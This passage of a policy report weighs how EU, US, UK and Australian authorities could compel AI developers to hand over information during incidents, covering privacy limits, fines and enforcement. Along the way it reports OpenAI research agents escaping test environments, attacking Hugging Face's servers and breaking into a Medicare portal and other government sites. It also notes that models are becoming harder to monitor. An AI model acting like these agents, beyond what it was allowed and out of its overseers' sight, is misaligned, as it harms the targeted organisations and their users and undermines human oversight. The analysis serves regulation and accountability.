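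On Friday 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents they had had, which ones had affected Europe and which models were responsible. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had already filed incident reports. But the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

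By then 108 days had passed since OpenAI named its models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who date the first questions about the incidents to October, which would shorten the wait by a few weeks at most. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the companies replied on 24 November, 18 days after the November questions. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

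The law caused little of this delay. From 2 August, the Commission could have asked OpenAI for a list of incidents and given it a day or two to answer. It may have wanted to start gently with companies that were new to its supervision, or it may have lacked staff who could understand the answers. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, urges the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

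It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. However, Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that come from *developing* them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

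The Commission seems to have a stronger case for requesting information than for imposing a fine. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, and Article 91 lets the Commission collect information to find out whether a provider has complied. A request that concerned only the unreleased model would be easier to resist. In an emergency, a company could gain a few days by contesting such a request, even if it eventually lost.

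Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that, under the Act, the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That threat may encourage companies to answer questions about the models they sell in Europe.

### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the American government its widest power to demand information. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get the goods it needed for national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand records and reports, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a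 fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

President Biden used this law for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, their protection of the model weights, and their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have given companies 30 days to answer its questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

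The revocation ended the reporting programme but left section 705 in force, so a president could issue a new order under it. The section's breadth would be useful in an AI crisis because an official could get logs, enter a data centre and question an engineer under a single law. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the section could apply if a model attacked a power grid.

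Using this power in an AI crisis would be most open to challenge over the inquiry's purpose, because investigating why a test went wrong is quite different from studying whether industry can supply the military. Critics of Biden's order argued that he had stretched the Act too far. The president must also have rules to ensure that officials first define the scope of an inquiry and check that no other agency already has adequate data. An official could do both in an hour with a prepared form, or in several weeks without one.

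Section 705 also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so any demand made now would depend on a later extension.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can order a company to file a special report that answers written questions, even if it doesn't suspect the company of wrongdoing. It used this power in January 2024 to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships in AI. They had 45 days to respond, and the FTC published its findings a year later. If the FTC suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can instead send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. Recipients usually get a few weeks and can ask the agency to withdraw or narrow the demand.

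An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

The FTC's powers are useful for investigating whether a company told its customers the truth. For instance, if OpenAI had promised that its tests could not reach the internet, the FTC could ask what OpenAI knew when it made the promise. The powers are poorly suited to the first day of a crisis, because the FTC has no general responsibility for national security and would have to explain how an attack on another company's servers hurt consumers. It could probably do so in this case, because Hugging Face's customers had data at risk.

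A congressional committee needs only a legitimate legislative purpose to issue a subpoena. That test is easy to meet while Congress is debating several AI bills. Committees usually write a letter first and allow a week or two for a reply. If a company defies a subpoena, the committee can ask for a contempt prosecution, and the Senate can also sue, but either may take months.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in early September. Congress is good at obtaining information, because executives who have to answer in public often produce documents that their lawyers had said were unavailable. But members of Congress cannot order a company to stop running a model, and many of them struggle to keep sensitive documents private. Control of a committee can also change during an inquiry, and Hawley's party will lose control of Senate committee subpoenas when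 it loses its majority in January.

### Search warrants

A search warrant is the fastest of the American substitutes. Investigators must show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular place contains evidence of a crime. A judge can approve the application within hours, by telephone if necessary, and the company gets no warning, so it can't delete anything first. The company doesn't have to be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a newspaper's office for photographs of a crime committed by others.

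A warrant could have worked surprisingly well on 16 July. Hugging Face found an OpenAI server address during its investigation, and investigators might have used it to obtain a warrant for OpenAI's records of who was using the server.

A warrant would become harder to justify as investigators learned that the AI agents had acted without instructions, because a prosecutor would find it harder to name an intentional crime. Further searches might need a different legal basis, for example that somebody at the company had lied or destroyed records. Officials would still want to find other copies of the model, but would have weaker legal grounds to search for them.

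A warrant lets officers copy a server, but it doesn't let them make an engineer explain what is on it. It also doesn't normally require a company to run new tests on a model. A judge expects investigators to describe what they are looking for, which is difficult when AI agents may have left their messages anywhere.

### The directive to Anthropic

Officials can also restrict a company without collecting much evidence. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, reportedly with a 90-minute deadline. The restriction came before the two sides had exchanged evidence in any detail.

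Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and sometimes to foreign citizens inside the United States. The Commerce Department can act quickly because it can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, and the law largely shields such decisions from ordinary judicial review. A developer that had prepared could cut off a set of accounts in 90 minutes, but it could hardly collect its test results, explain them and persuade a sceptical official in that time, especially if the official had not explained the concern.

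The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the Commerce Department demand records and subpoena witnesses to enforce export controls, so the department could have asked questions first without a new law. Using that power would take longer, and if officials think a foreign government is about to obtain a dangerous capability, they may be right not to wait. But a 90-minute deadline can justify only a first, temporary step. The official could attach three or four questions to the directive and make its renewal depend on the answers, so that the restriction doesn't last longer than the reason for it.

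This law also covers only some crises, because if a model in an American data centre attacked an American hospital, there might be no export involved.

### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it was still before the House of Commons in June 2026. The bill would update rules from 2018 that already let regulators demand information from certain providers of essential and digital services. It would extend the rules to larger data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. These companies would have to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

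Under the government's bill, regulators could serve notices requiring information from the companies they supervise. If a threat to a network or information system endangered national security, a minister could direct a company to take necessary and proportionate steps, and could demand information to check that it had complied. The bill itself contains these powers, whereas the shutdown power is in a proposed amendment, NC12.

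The bill's powers would reach AI developers mostly by accident. They would cover a data centre in Slough, whose operator could identify the customer renting the machines. They would also cover the developer itself if it ran a large enough data centre in Britain, or if a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier to an organisation such as a hospital trust or an electricity company. Designation would need to happen before a crisis, because the regulator has to consult the company first and that takes time. The bill would give a minister very little help in questioning an American developer about a research model running in Texas.

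### Could existing powers be enough?

| Power | Purpose the law requires | Evidence it can reach | Usual time for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Assessing compliance or investigating systemic risk | Documents, answers and the model itself | Set case by case; 18 days for the November questions |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | National defence, including critical infrastructure | Records, premises and sworn testimony | 30 days under the rule proposed in 2024 |
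| FTC demands | Consumer protection or competition | Documents, written answers and testimony | Several weeks |
| Congressional subpoena | A legitimate legislative purpose | Documents and testimony | One or two weeks, or months if the company resists |
| Search warrant | Evidence of a crime | Whatever the officers can find and copy | Hours to days |
| UK bill | Security of networks and information systems | Information from the companies it covers | Set in each notice |

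A government lawyer could reasonably argue that officials need no new power. Together, these laws let officials obtain logs and weights, enter buildings and question witnesses. Judges and agencies have used most of them for decades, so their limits are roughly known. A dedicated power would give one more official a reason to look through companies' files. It might also take years to put in place, as has happened with the unfinished American rule on reporting cyber incidents.

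The Commission's experience supports part of this argument. It had the legal powers it needed in August but did not ask about the incidents until the autumn. A new statute would not have made it more willing to use them. The Commission would have done better with a duty officer, a prepared list of questions and engineers who could understand the replies, none of which requires legislation.

But the argument assumes that a crisis will fit one of the purposes in the table. In late May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team saw test agents reaching the internet. A government that had heard about it would have had good reason to ask questions, but would have struggled to find a power to compel answers. Nobody had evidence of a crime or of harm to consumers, and nothing suggested an export. The EU's powers had not yet started, and OpenAI could have cited the research exemption. The remaining option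 was the Defense Production Act, which would have helped only if it was in force and a court accepted that a strange test result was related to national defence.

Officials also lose time choosing the right legal purpose for a demand. An FBI agent, an FTC lawyer and a Commerce official might each have part of the authority they need, and rules on sharing evidence could stop them from combining what they find. A company that wanted to cooperate might receive three overlapping demands at once.

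Europe could probably fix most of its problem with a short amendment to the AI Act, which already covers the right companies and evidence. The amendment would set a deadline in hours for answering a few urgent questions and confirm that the Commission can ask about models that a provider uses only internally. The case for a dedicated power is stronger in the United States, because none of its existing powers is both quick and clearly meant for this purpose. Congress could keep the power narrow by limiting it to questions about a suspected AI incident and letting it expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

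Until Congress acts, a search warrant is probably the best tool American officials have, at least when an AI incident looks like a crime. The Justice Department could draft an application now, with a description of agent logs and model weights that a judge would accept, and leave blanks for the company's name and the server's address.

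## Protecting trade secrets, personal data and security

Officials who obtain a developer's records have to protect them, whichever law they use. A competitor that saw the files could learn how the company trains its models. A foreign state or a criminal could find attack code, passwords or details of a model's weaknesses. Officials could also read the private conversations of people unconnected to the crisis.

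A safeguard against one of these harms may not protect against the others. A hacker could still steal records that a rule keeps from journalists, and an official with a password could read a stranger's medical questions even if the server is well defended.

| Harm | Safeguards that help most | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor learns a commercial secret | Exemption from freedom-of-information requests; limits on onward sharing; penalties for leaks | An official takes a job with a rival and remembers what they read |
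| A state or criminal obtains dangerous material | Reading it on the company's premises; need-to-know access; early deletion | Someone steals the material while officials still need it |
| Officials gain users' private conversations | A judge's approval; a stated purpose; a ban on use in unrelated prosecutions; deletion dates | People confide less in chatbots once they know officials can look |

Government computers are not always safer than a company's. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where CISA, the agency that would carry out the Kill Switch Act, kept chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but it had to warn the companies of a possible theft. Officials can avoid this risk by reading sensitive files at the company, though the company may then see which files interest them.

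### What the clauses protect

The FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives, would let a developer redact trade secrets, security details and its methods of preventing risks before publishing a report. The developer would have to explain each redaction, keep the hidden text for five years and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. However, another clause is inconsistent with this requirement, because it gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy of the yearly audit report on request. A developer could cite that clause to withhold the unredacted version.

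The bill also exempts only some records from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. It exempts the reports of IVOs, the largest developers' private assessors, and the supporting material, but not incident reports or the unredacted copies. Commerce could usually withhold those under FOIA's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, but a requester could sue over each withheld passage.

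Even the exemption for assessors' reports may have a flaw. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new law that creates this kind of exemption to cite the exact paragraph that allows it. The FRONTIER Act cites only the section as a whole. A judge might excuse the omission because Congress's intention is obvious, but Congress could easily add the missing reference.

The need-to-know limit on incident reports applies to Commerce's staff but not to the staff of state attorneys general who choose to receive them, and the bill doesn't override state public-records laws. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job, but the law that sets those penalties doesn't cover state employees. Commerce could write rules on how states receive the reports, which might solve part of the problem.

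Users get the least protection. The developer could remove personal information from the public version of an assessor's report, but officials could still read it in the full version. The five-year retention periods for companies and assessors are minimums, and Commerce has no deadline for deleting anything. A developer that challenges an emergency order would also see everything the Commerce Secretary relied on, which could include a victim's logs or a competitor's test results. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill, so she could still fix these problems.

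The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, has stronger protections against public disclosure. It cites the correct FOIA paragraph, bars disclosure under state and local records laws, and provides that a company doesn't give up trade-secret protection or legal privilege by filing a report. When Commerce shares a report with another agency, the same restrictions apply to that agency.

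But Commerce could share reports widely, including with intelligence agencies and the police, and the restrictions on use protect only the developer. If a company attached a customer's conversation to a report about a model that had evaded its safeguards, Commerce could pass the conversation to the FBI. Nothing in the bill would stop prosecutors from using it against the customer over something unrelated, such as unpaid taxes. The bill has no clause on users' personal data and no deletion date.

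Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The article's duty of confidentiality also binds outside experts who help apply the Act.

Article 78 still relies heavily on trust in the authorities. The authority itself usually decides when it no longer needs the data. The article does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law, so a conversation collected for a safety inquiry might still reach a prosecutor. It also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement, and it sets no penalty of its own for a leak. Someone drafting an emergency law could take the FOIA exemption from the American incident-reporting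 bill and the necessity and deletion rules from Article 78, but would have to write new protection against unrelated prosecutions.

### The industry's objection

When Trahan and Jay Obernolte published an earlier draft of their legislation in June, the trade group NetChoice objected to its audit and data-sharing requirements. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, warned that these requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, replied that having no outside verification would be riskier.

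Regulators already hold valuable secrets, such as drug companies' manufacturing methods and pesticide makers' test data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep a trade secret and then discloses it. A clear promise of secrecy in the law would therefore give an AI developer a basis for seeking compensation. But compensation can't restore the secret, and a court might take years to award it.

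The objection is strongest when applied to large collections of information that a government keeps in case it needs them. It is much weaker for urgent questions, because a competitor gains little from learning that a model is still running in a particular data centre. An emergency law could reasonably require immediate answers to such questions while letting the company show its training methods only on its own premises.

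Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that strong confidentiality would encourage companies to report problems, and that disclosures should go only to authorised staff. Maldonado also criticises how the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. Officials presented their evidence verbally, and public accounts differ on what each side said. Officials should therefore put any demand for information in writing, even if only in half a page. Without a written demand, it is hard for a company to show a judge that officials asked for too much, or for officials to show that the company held something back.

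### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but an agency can subpoena a company's own records fairly easily. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the agency must have authority for the inquiry, describe what it wants clearly enough, and ask for reasonably relevant information. The demand also can't be unreasonably burdensome. The agency doesn't need probable cause to believe that anyone has broken the law.

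The company must normally have a chance to contest a demand before it is punished for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotel owners show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, or risk arrest, because the owners had no chance to go to a neutral decision-maker first. The Court added that an officer who suspected an owner would tamper with the register could guard it until a hearing. A preservation order would similarly protect the company's logs until a hearing.

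Users' conversations are harder to get. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with similar records in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene. The Court held 6–3 that this was a search, even though it covered only a short time and Google held the data. It compared a user's stored location history to emails, documents and photographs. It left open whether the warrant was valid, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains.

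The ruling doesn't mention AI, but *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the ruling weakens the government's best case for reading chat logs without a warrant, which is that people give up their privacy when they type into a company's system. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law, argues that the federal Stored Communications Act separately requires a warrant for prompts and responses.

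Some judges would disagree. Fallon notes that before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the three dissenters in *Chatrie* that the majority had gone too far, according to CyberScoop. But a prompt is often more revealing than a search term, and evidence from an unlawful search may be useless in court, so officials should plan on needing a warrant for users' conversations.

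The government could argue that a safety inquiry needs less justification than a criminal investigation, but not successfully if the results go straight to prosecutors. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a public hospital's policy of testing pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and giving the results to the police. Banning the use of information obtained under emergency powers in unrelated prosecutions would therefore protect users and make the powers easier to defend in court.

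Officials can search without a warrant if waiting would put people in danger or let someone destroy evidence, but only for as long as the emergency lasts and only as far as it requires. The Stored Communications Act has a separate emergency rule that lets a provider give the government users' messages if it believes in good faith that someone is at risk of death or serious injury. The provider can refuse, and the rule wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face unless somebody was at physical risk.

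### Records and opinions

A developer might also argue that a demand for information compels it to speak, which the First Amendment limits. This argument is weak when officials ask for existing logs, but stronger when they ask the company to write down its views. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court treated the reports as compelled speech, even though they would have gone to the state and not to the public.

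Keeping an answer confidential therefore doesn't settle whether officials may demand it. They would be safer asking "Which copies are running?" than "Why is your model a danger to the public?" They could work out the answer to the second question themselves.

Under the First Amendment, the government can probably demand model weights more easily than a written explanation. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment is likely to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. They were writing about limits on releasing models, but if weights aren't speech, it is hard to see how handing over a copy could be compelled speech.

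### Proportionality in Europe

In the EU, an interference with privacy must be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. *Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned Estonian phone records that showed who had called whom and from where. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court or an independent body must normally approve access to such records in advance, though in urgent cases the review can follow shortly afterwards. The content of a conversation is usually more private than these records, so a court would probably expect at least as much protection for chat logs.

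European companies can also rely on these principles. In 2020 the European Commission, investigating Facebook under competition law, demanded every document containing any of a long list of phrases, including "big question". Facebook complained that the search would catch employees' medical and family details. The president of the EU's General Court ordered that a few Commission staff view sensitive personal documents in a "virtual data room" with Facebook's lawyers present. The court upheld the demand in 2023. A similar data room would suit an AI inquiry, but the order came nearly six months after the Commission's demand, so an authority should agree on the software and the rules before it needs them.

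### One demand for seven days of logs

Suppose that on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, an American official had used a new emergency power to order every large developer to hand over all user logs from the previous seven days. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, OpenAI alone would have had to hand over at least 17.5 billion private messages.

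The demand would pass part of the *Morton Salt* test, since the official has authority to investigate and the dates are clear. Relevance would be hard to show, because at most a tiny share of the messages could relate to the attack. Without a warrant, the demand would almost certainly fail under *Chatrie*. Even a warrant might not be enough, because it has to describe particular things to search for and this one would describe everybody. Stanford CIS (2025) similarly criticizes warrants for everyone who was in a certain place or typed a certain search as inherently overbroad. The danger exception could justify a quick search for a machine that was attacking someone at that moment, but hardly a search of a week of strangers' conversations. In Europe, the demand would not qualify as strictly necessary.

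The official can fix this by asking for less at each step.

| Version of the demand | What officials would see | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over all user logs for seven days | Billions of private conversations | Almost certainly not |
| Preserve those logs for 14 days | Nothing | Probably |
| Search the company's own research and test runs for traces of the attack | Model names, job numbers and times | Yes, with an ordinary subpoena |
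| Search customers' connection records for the same traces | The number of matching accounts | Probably, though a court might require a warrant |
| Hand over conversations from the matching accounts, for the hours around each match | A few customers' messages | Yes, with a warrant, or without one if people are in immediate danger |

The traces should be specific, such as the address of a server the attackers used or a password they stole. The company searches every customer's connection records, so a civil-liberties lawyer might object that this amounts to a geofence search. But the search compares addresses without opening any conversations, and officials learn nothing about customers who don't match.

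They should also go back to the judge before identifying the person behind a number. In *Chatrie*, the police narrowed their list of phones in stages without returning to the magistrate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the later stages lacked particularity, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

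In July, the third version would have been enough. The attacking agents belonged to OpenAI's own research, so the official could have found them without reading any customer's conversations. The agents' transcripts might have contained private data taken from Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have needed to mask that data before handing the transcripts over. The seven-day demand would have intruded on hundreds of millions of people and might have missed the attackers, because it covered only user logs.

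Some crises require officials to read conversations from many people. If a model had started giving customers dangerous medical advice, an investigator would need to know how often it happened. A random sample would usually be enough, and the investigator could probably start with a few thousand conversations. By comparison, a judge in a copyright case brought by newspapers and other publishers ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Even without those details, people often describe their lives closely enough for a reader to recognise them.

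### When emergency access becomes surveillance

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the government must get a warrant before it reads chat logs, and that people would otherwise be afraid to use chatbots to learn or seek help. Emergency powers worry civil-liberties groups more than most other powers do because officials decide when there is an emergency.

There is good reason to worry that agencies will misuse powers to obtain information. Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" asking for customers' records immediately, and the companies complied. Many of the letters promised a subpoena that nobody had requested, and the Justice Department's inspector general found that in some cases there had been no emergency. From 2006 the National Security Agency also collected records of most Americans' phone calls under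 a law that covered only "relevant" records. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because some of the records in it might be.

Requiring a judge's approval is not enough, because a secret court repeatedly approved the phone programme after hearing only from the government. Congress ended it in 2015 by requiring officials to name a "specific selection term", such as a person or an account, and by letting outside lawyers argue against the government in important cases. An AI law could do the same, with the traces in a narrowed demand serving as selection terms and a security-cleared lawyer speaking for users, who won't know that anyone has asked for their conversations. The company can't be relied on to represent them, since its main interest may be to satisfy the officials and get its model back.

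These rules would sometimes slow officials down. If an attacker changed servers every few minutes, a demand tied to one address would soon be out of date. Officials could instead describe a pattern of behaviour and ask the judge to approve it, but a loose description would bring back the problem the rules are meant to prevent.

### Review within hours

An official should be able to order a company to preserve records immediately, without a judge's approval. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act already lets the government require an online service to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it asks again. That law probably doesn't cover a company's internal research logs, so an AI law should. It should also set a shorter time limit for preserving users' conversations. For several months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case made OpenAI keep conversations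 that users had deleted, which many of them found alarming.

The official would then send a short written demand stating the suspected incident, the records sought, and how the answer would change what the official does next. The last item would help a judge spot a demand made only to look for something interesting. A judge on call would hear the official, the company and the users' lawyer by phone and decide within perhaps six hours. An independent engineer should be available to tell the judge whether a narrower search would work, because few judges could assess that themselves.

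Questions about the company's own machines, such as whether a model is still running, could have a deadline of an hour or two. Before the deadline, the company could ask the judge to cancel the questions, and no penalty would build up until the judge had ruled, though most companies would probably answer instead.

If people's lives were at risk and no judge was available, officials could see the records first and seek approval within 24 hours. If the judge refused, they could not use the records and would have to delete them. Other emergency powers also let officials act before getting approval, but with longer deadlines. American officials who start emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent must apply to a court within seven days, and a British judge must review an urgent interception warrant within three working days. The deadline for an AI demand can be shorter because the inquiry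 should take only days.

The legislature should hear about an emergency demand for information soon after officials make it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to send four congressional committees a copy of any emergency order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, ten congressional leaders and committee chairs would hear within 48 hours about a report of imminent or ongoing serious harm. These duties cover orders and companies' reports, so Congress would need to extend them to officials' demands for information.

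A useful report would state how many people's conversations officials read, how many of those conversations turned out to be irrelevant, and whether officials deleted the irrelevant ones on time. An inspector general should be able to check those figures against the original demands, since an inspector general exposed the FBI's letters. Officials should also tell the people whose conversations they read, once doing so would no longer help an attacker.

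## Enforcing a demand, including against companies abroad

All these safeguards assume that the company eventually answers, but it might refuse, ask for more time, or leave the important part out of its reply. An open refusal is probably the easiest to deal with, because a judge can see it at once. American agencies generally can't punish a refusal themselves and have to ask a federal court to order the company to comply. If the company disobeys the order, it is in contempt, and the judge can fine it for every day it fails to comply or jail a responsible executive until it complies.

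Fines that grow over time can persuade a company to comply. In 2008 the American government asked a secret court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day, doubling every week, for refusing to hand over users' communications. Yahoo complied, but only after months of litigation. In an AI crisis, the threat of a penalty has to make a company comply before anyone goes to court.

### Which penalties cover withheld information

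The American bills reserve their largest fines for companies that disobey an emergency order. The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for withholding information as for keeping a dangerous model on the market. That maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| What the company does | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
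| Fails to report an incident | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day | Up to 3% or €15 million |
| Ignores an official's demand for records | No general power to demand them | Unclear | Up to 3% or €15 million |
| Shuts out an evaluator | Up to $1 million a day, for a private assessor | Unclear, for inspectors after an order | Up to 3% or €15 million |
| Deletes logs after an emergency order | No duty to preserve them | Up to $20 million a day | No specific penalty |
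| Disobeys an order to restrict a model | Up to $10 million a day; prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day | Up to 3% or €15 million |

As introduced in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would allow up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order or directs someone else to. The bill sets no prison term for an executive who hides the evidence that would have justified the order. Its ban on false statements covers the reports that developers publish with new models but not incident reports, so prosecutors would have to use the general law against lying to federal officials.

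The Kill Switch Act, also before the US House of Representatives, lets the Homeland Security Secretary fine a company for violating "this section", but doesn't explicitly make ignoring a subpoena a violation. A government lawyer would argue that it is one, since the same section creates the subpoena power. The fines apply only to companies the bill covers, so a smaller cloud provider could ignore a subpoena without risking a fine. The Secretary must also hold a hearing before fining anyone. A minor or technical violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days, and a company that sent an incomplete response might claim that the omission was technical.

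The EU's rules deal with incomplete replies better, because the Commission can fine a company for giving one. The fine has no daily rate, but the Commission must consider how long the violation lasted. It must also hear the company before imposing a fine.

If companies can be fined for honest mistakes, their lawyers will check every sentence and their answers will arrive late. On 23 July 2026, for example, OpenAI could honestly have told an official that no version of its unreleased model was running, and been wrong. EU law punishes only intentional or negligent failures. An emergency law could go further and waive the fine for any company that answers on time and in good faith, and promptly corrects its mistakes.

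### Is $1 million a day enough?

Axios reported on 29 September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If that is right, the company takes in about $192 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be about 0.5% of its revenue, $2 million about 1%, and $20 million about 10%. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover. On turnover of $70 billion, that would be $2.1 billion, or eleven days of revenue. But OpenAI is growing fast, so last year's turnover was probably lower. If it were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about three days of revenue at the current rate.

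Whether a fine of $1 million a day is enough depends on why the company is holding back. It probably is enough if the company only wants to avoid the expense of searching its records. OpenAI has said that it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so the fine would cost more than the search.

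The $1 million daily fine looks much too small if an honest answer might lead to a shutdown. Suppose the model earns a quarter of OpenAI's revenue, or $48 million a day, and a shutdown would last as long as the company could otherwise have kept quiet. Refusing to answer and paying the fine would then cost less than answering honestly whenever an honest answer raises the chance of a shutdown by more than about 2 percentage points. With a $20 million daily fine, the threshold would be about 42 percentage points, but neither American bill would impose a fine that large just for refusing to answer.

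This arithmetic leaves out a lot. The percentages are shares of revenue, not profit, so they understate the harm to a company that is losing money. On the other hand, the bills set maximum fines, and a company may expect to pay less or not to be caught. Customers and investors may also leave a company they think is hiding something. Executives who would risk the company's money may be much more careful if they could go to prison.

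A flat fine also burdens smaller companies more than larger ones. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for a "large" developer would earn about $46,000 a day, so $1 million would be nearly 22 days of its revenue. A daily fine set as a share of revenue would treat companies of different sizes more evenly. Another option is a fine that starts at $1 million and doubles every day, which would exceed OpenAI's daily revenue on the ninth day.

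Keeping a temporary restriction in place until a company answers may be a better threat than any fine. The Commerce Department could have done this with Anthropic in June. A company that stayed silent because it feared a shutdown would then lose the same revenue anyway. A judge would need the power to lift the restriction if the company truly couldn't answer.

### The Australian Medicare case

A government has less leverage over a company that keeps its records, staff and most of its money abroad. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research agent looking for figures on medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, according to emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November and that Information Age drew on for *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.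 On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

The email came 84 days after the break-in. For about the first 55 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so no penalty could have made it report sooner. For the other 29 days, it knew but didn't tell Australia. With a duty to report within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by about 15 August.

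The government then added its own nine-day delay, which more power over OpenAI would not have prevented. Services Australia's staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September.

Once officials started asking questions, they depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The Australian Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team on 16 September. The next day it helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco, but the call was set for five days later. Ministers' early account was also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that they said the agents' contact with three other government websites looked normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in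 at least five, some of it non-public.

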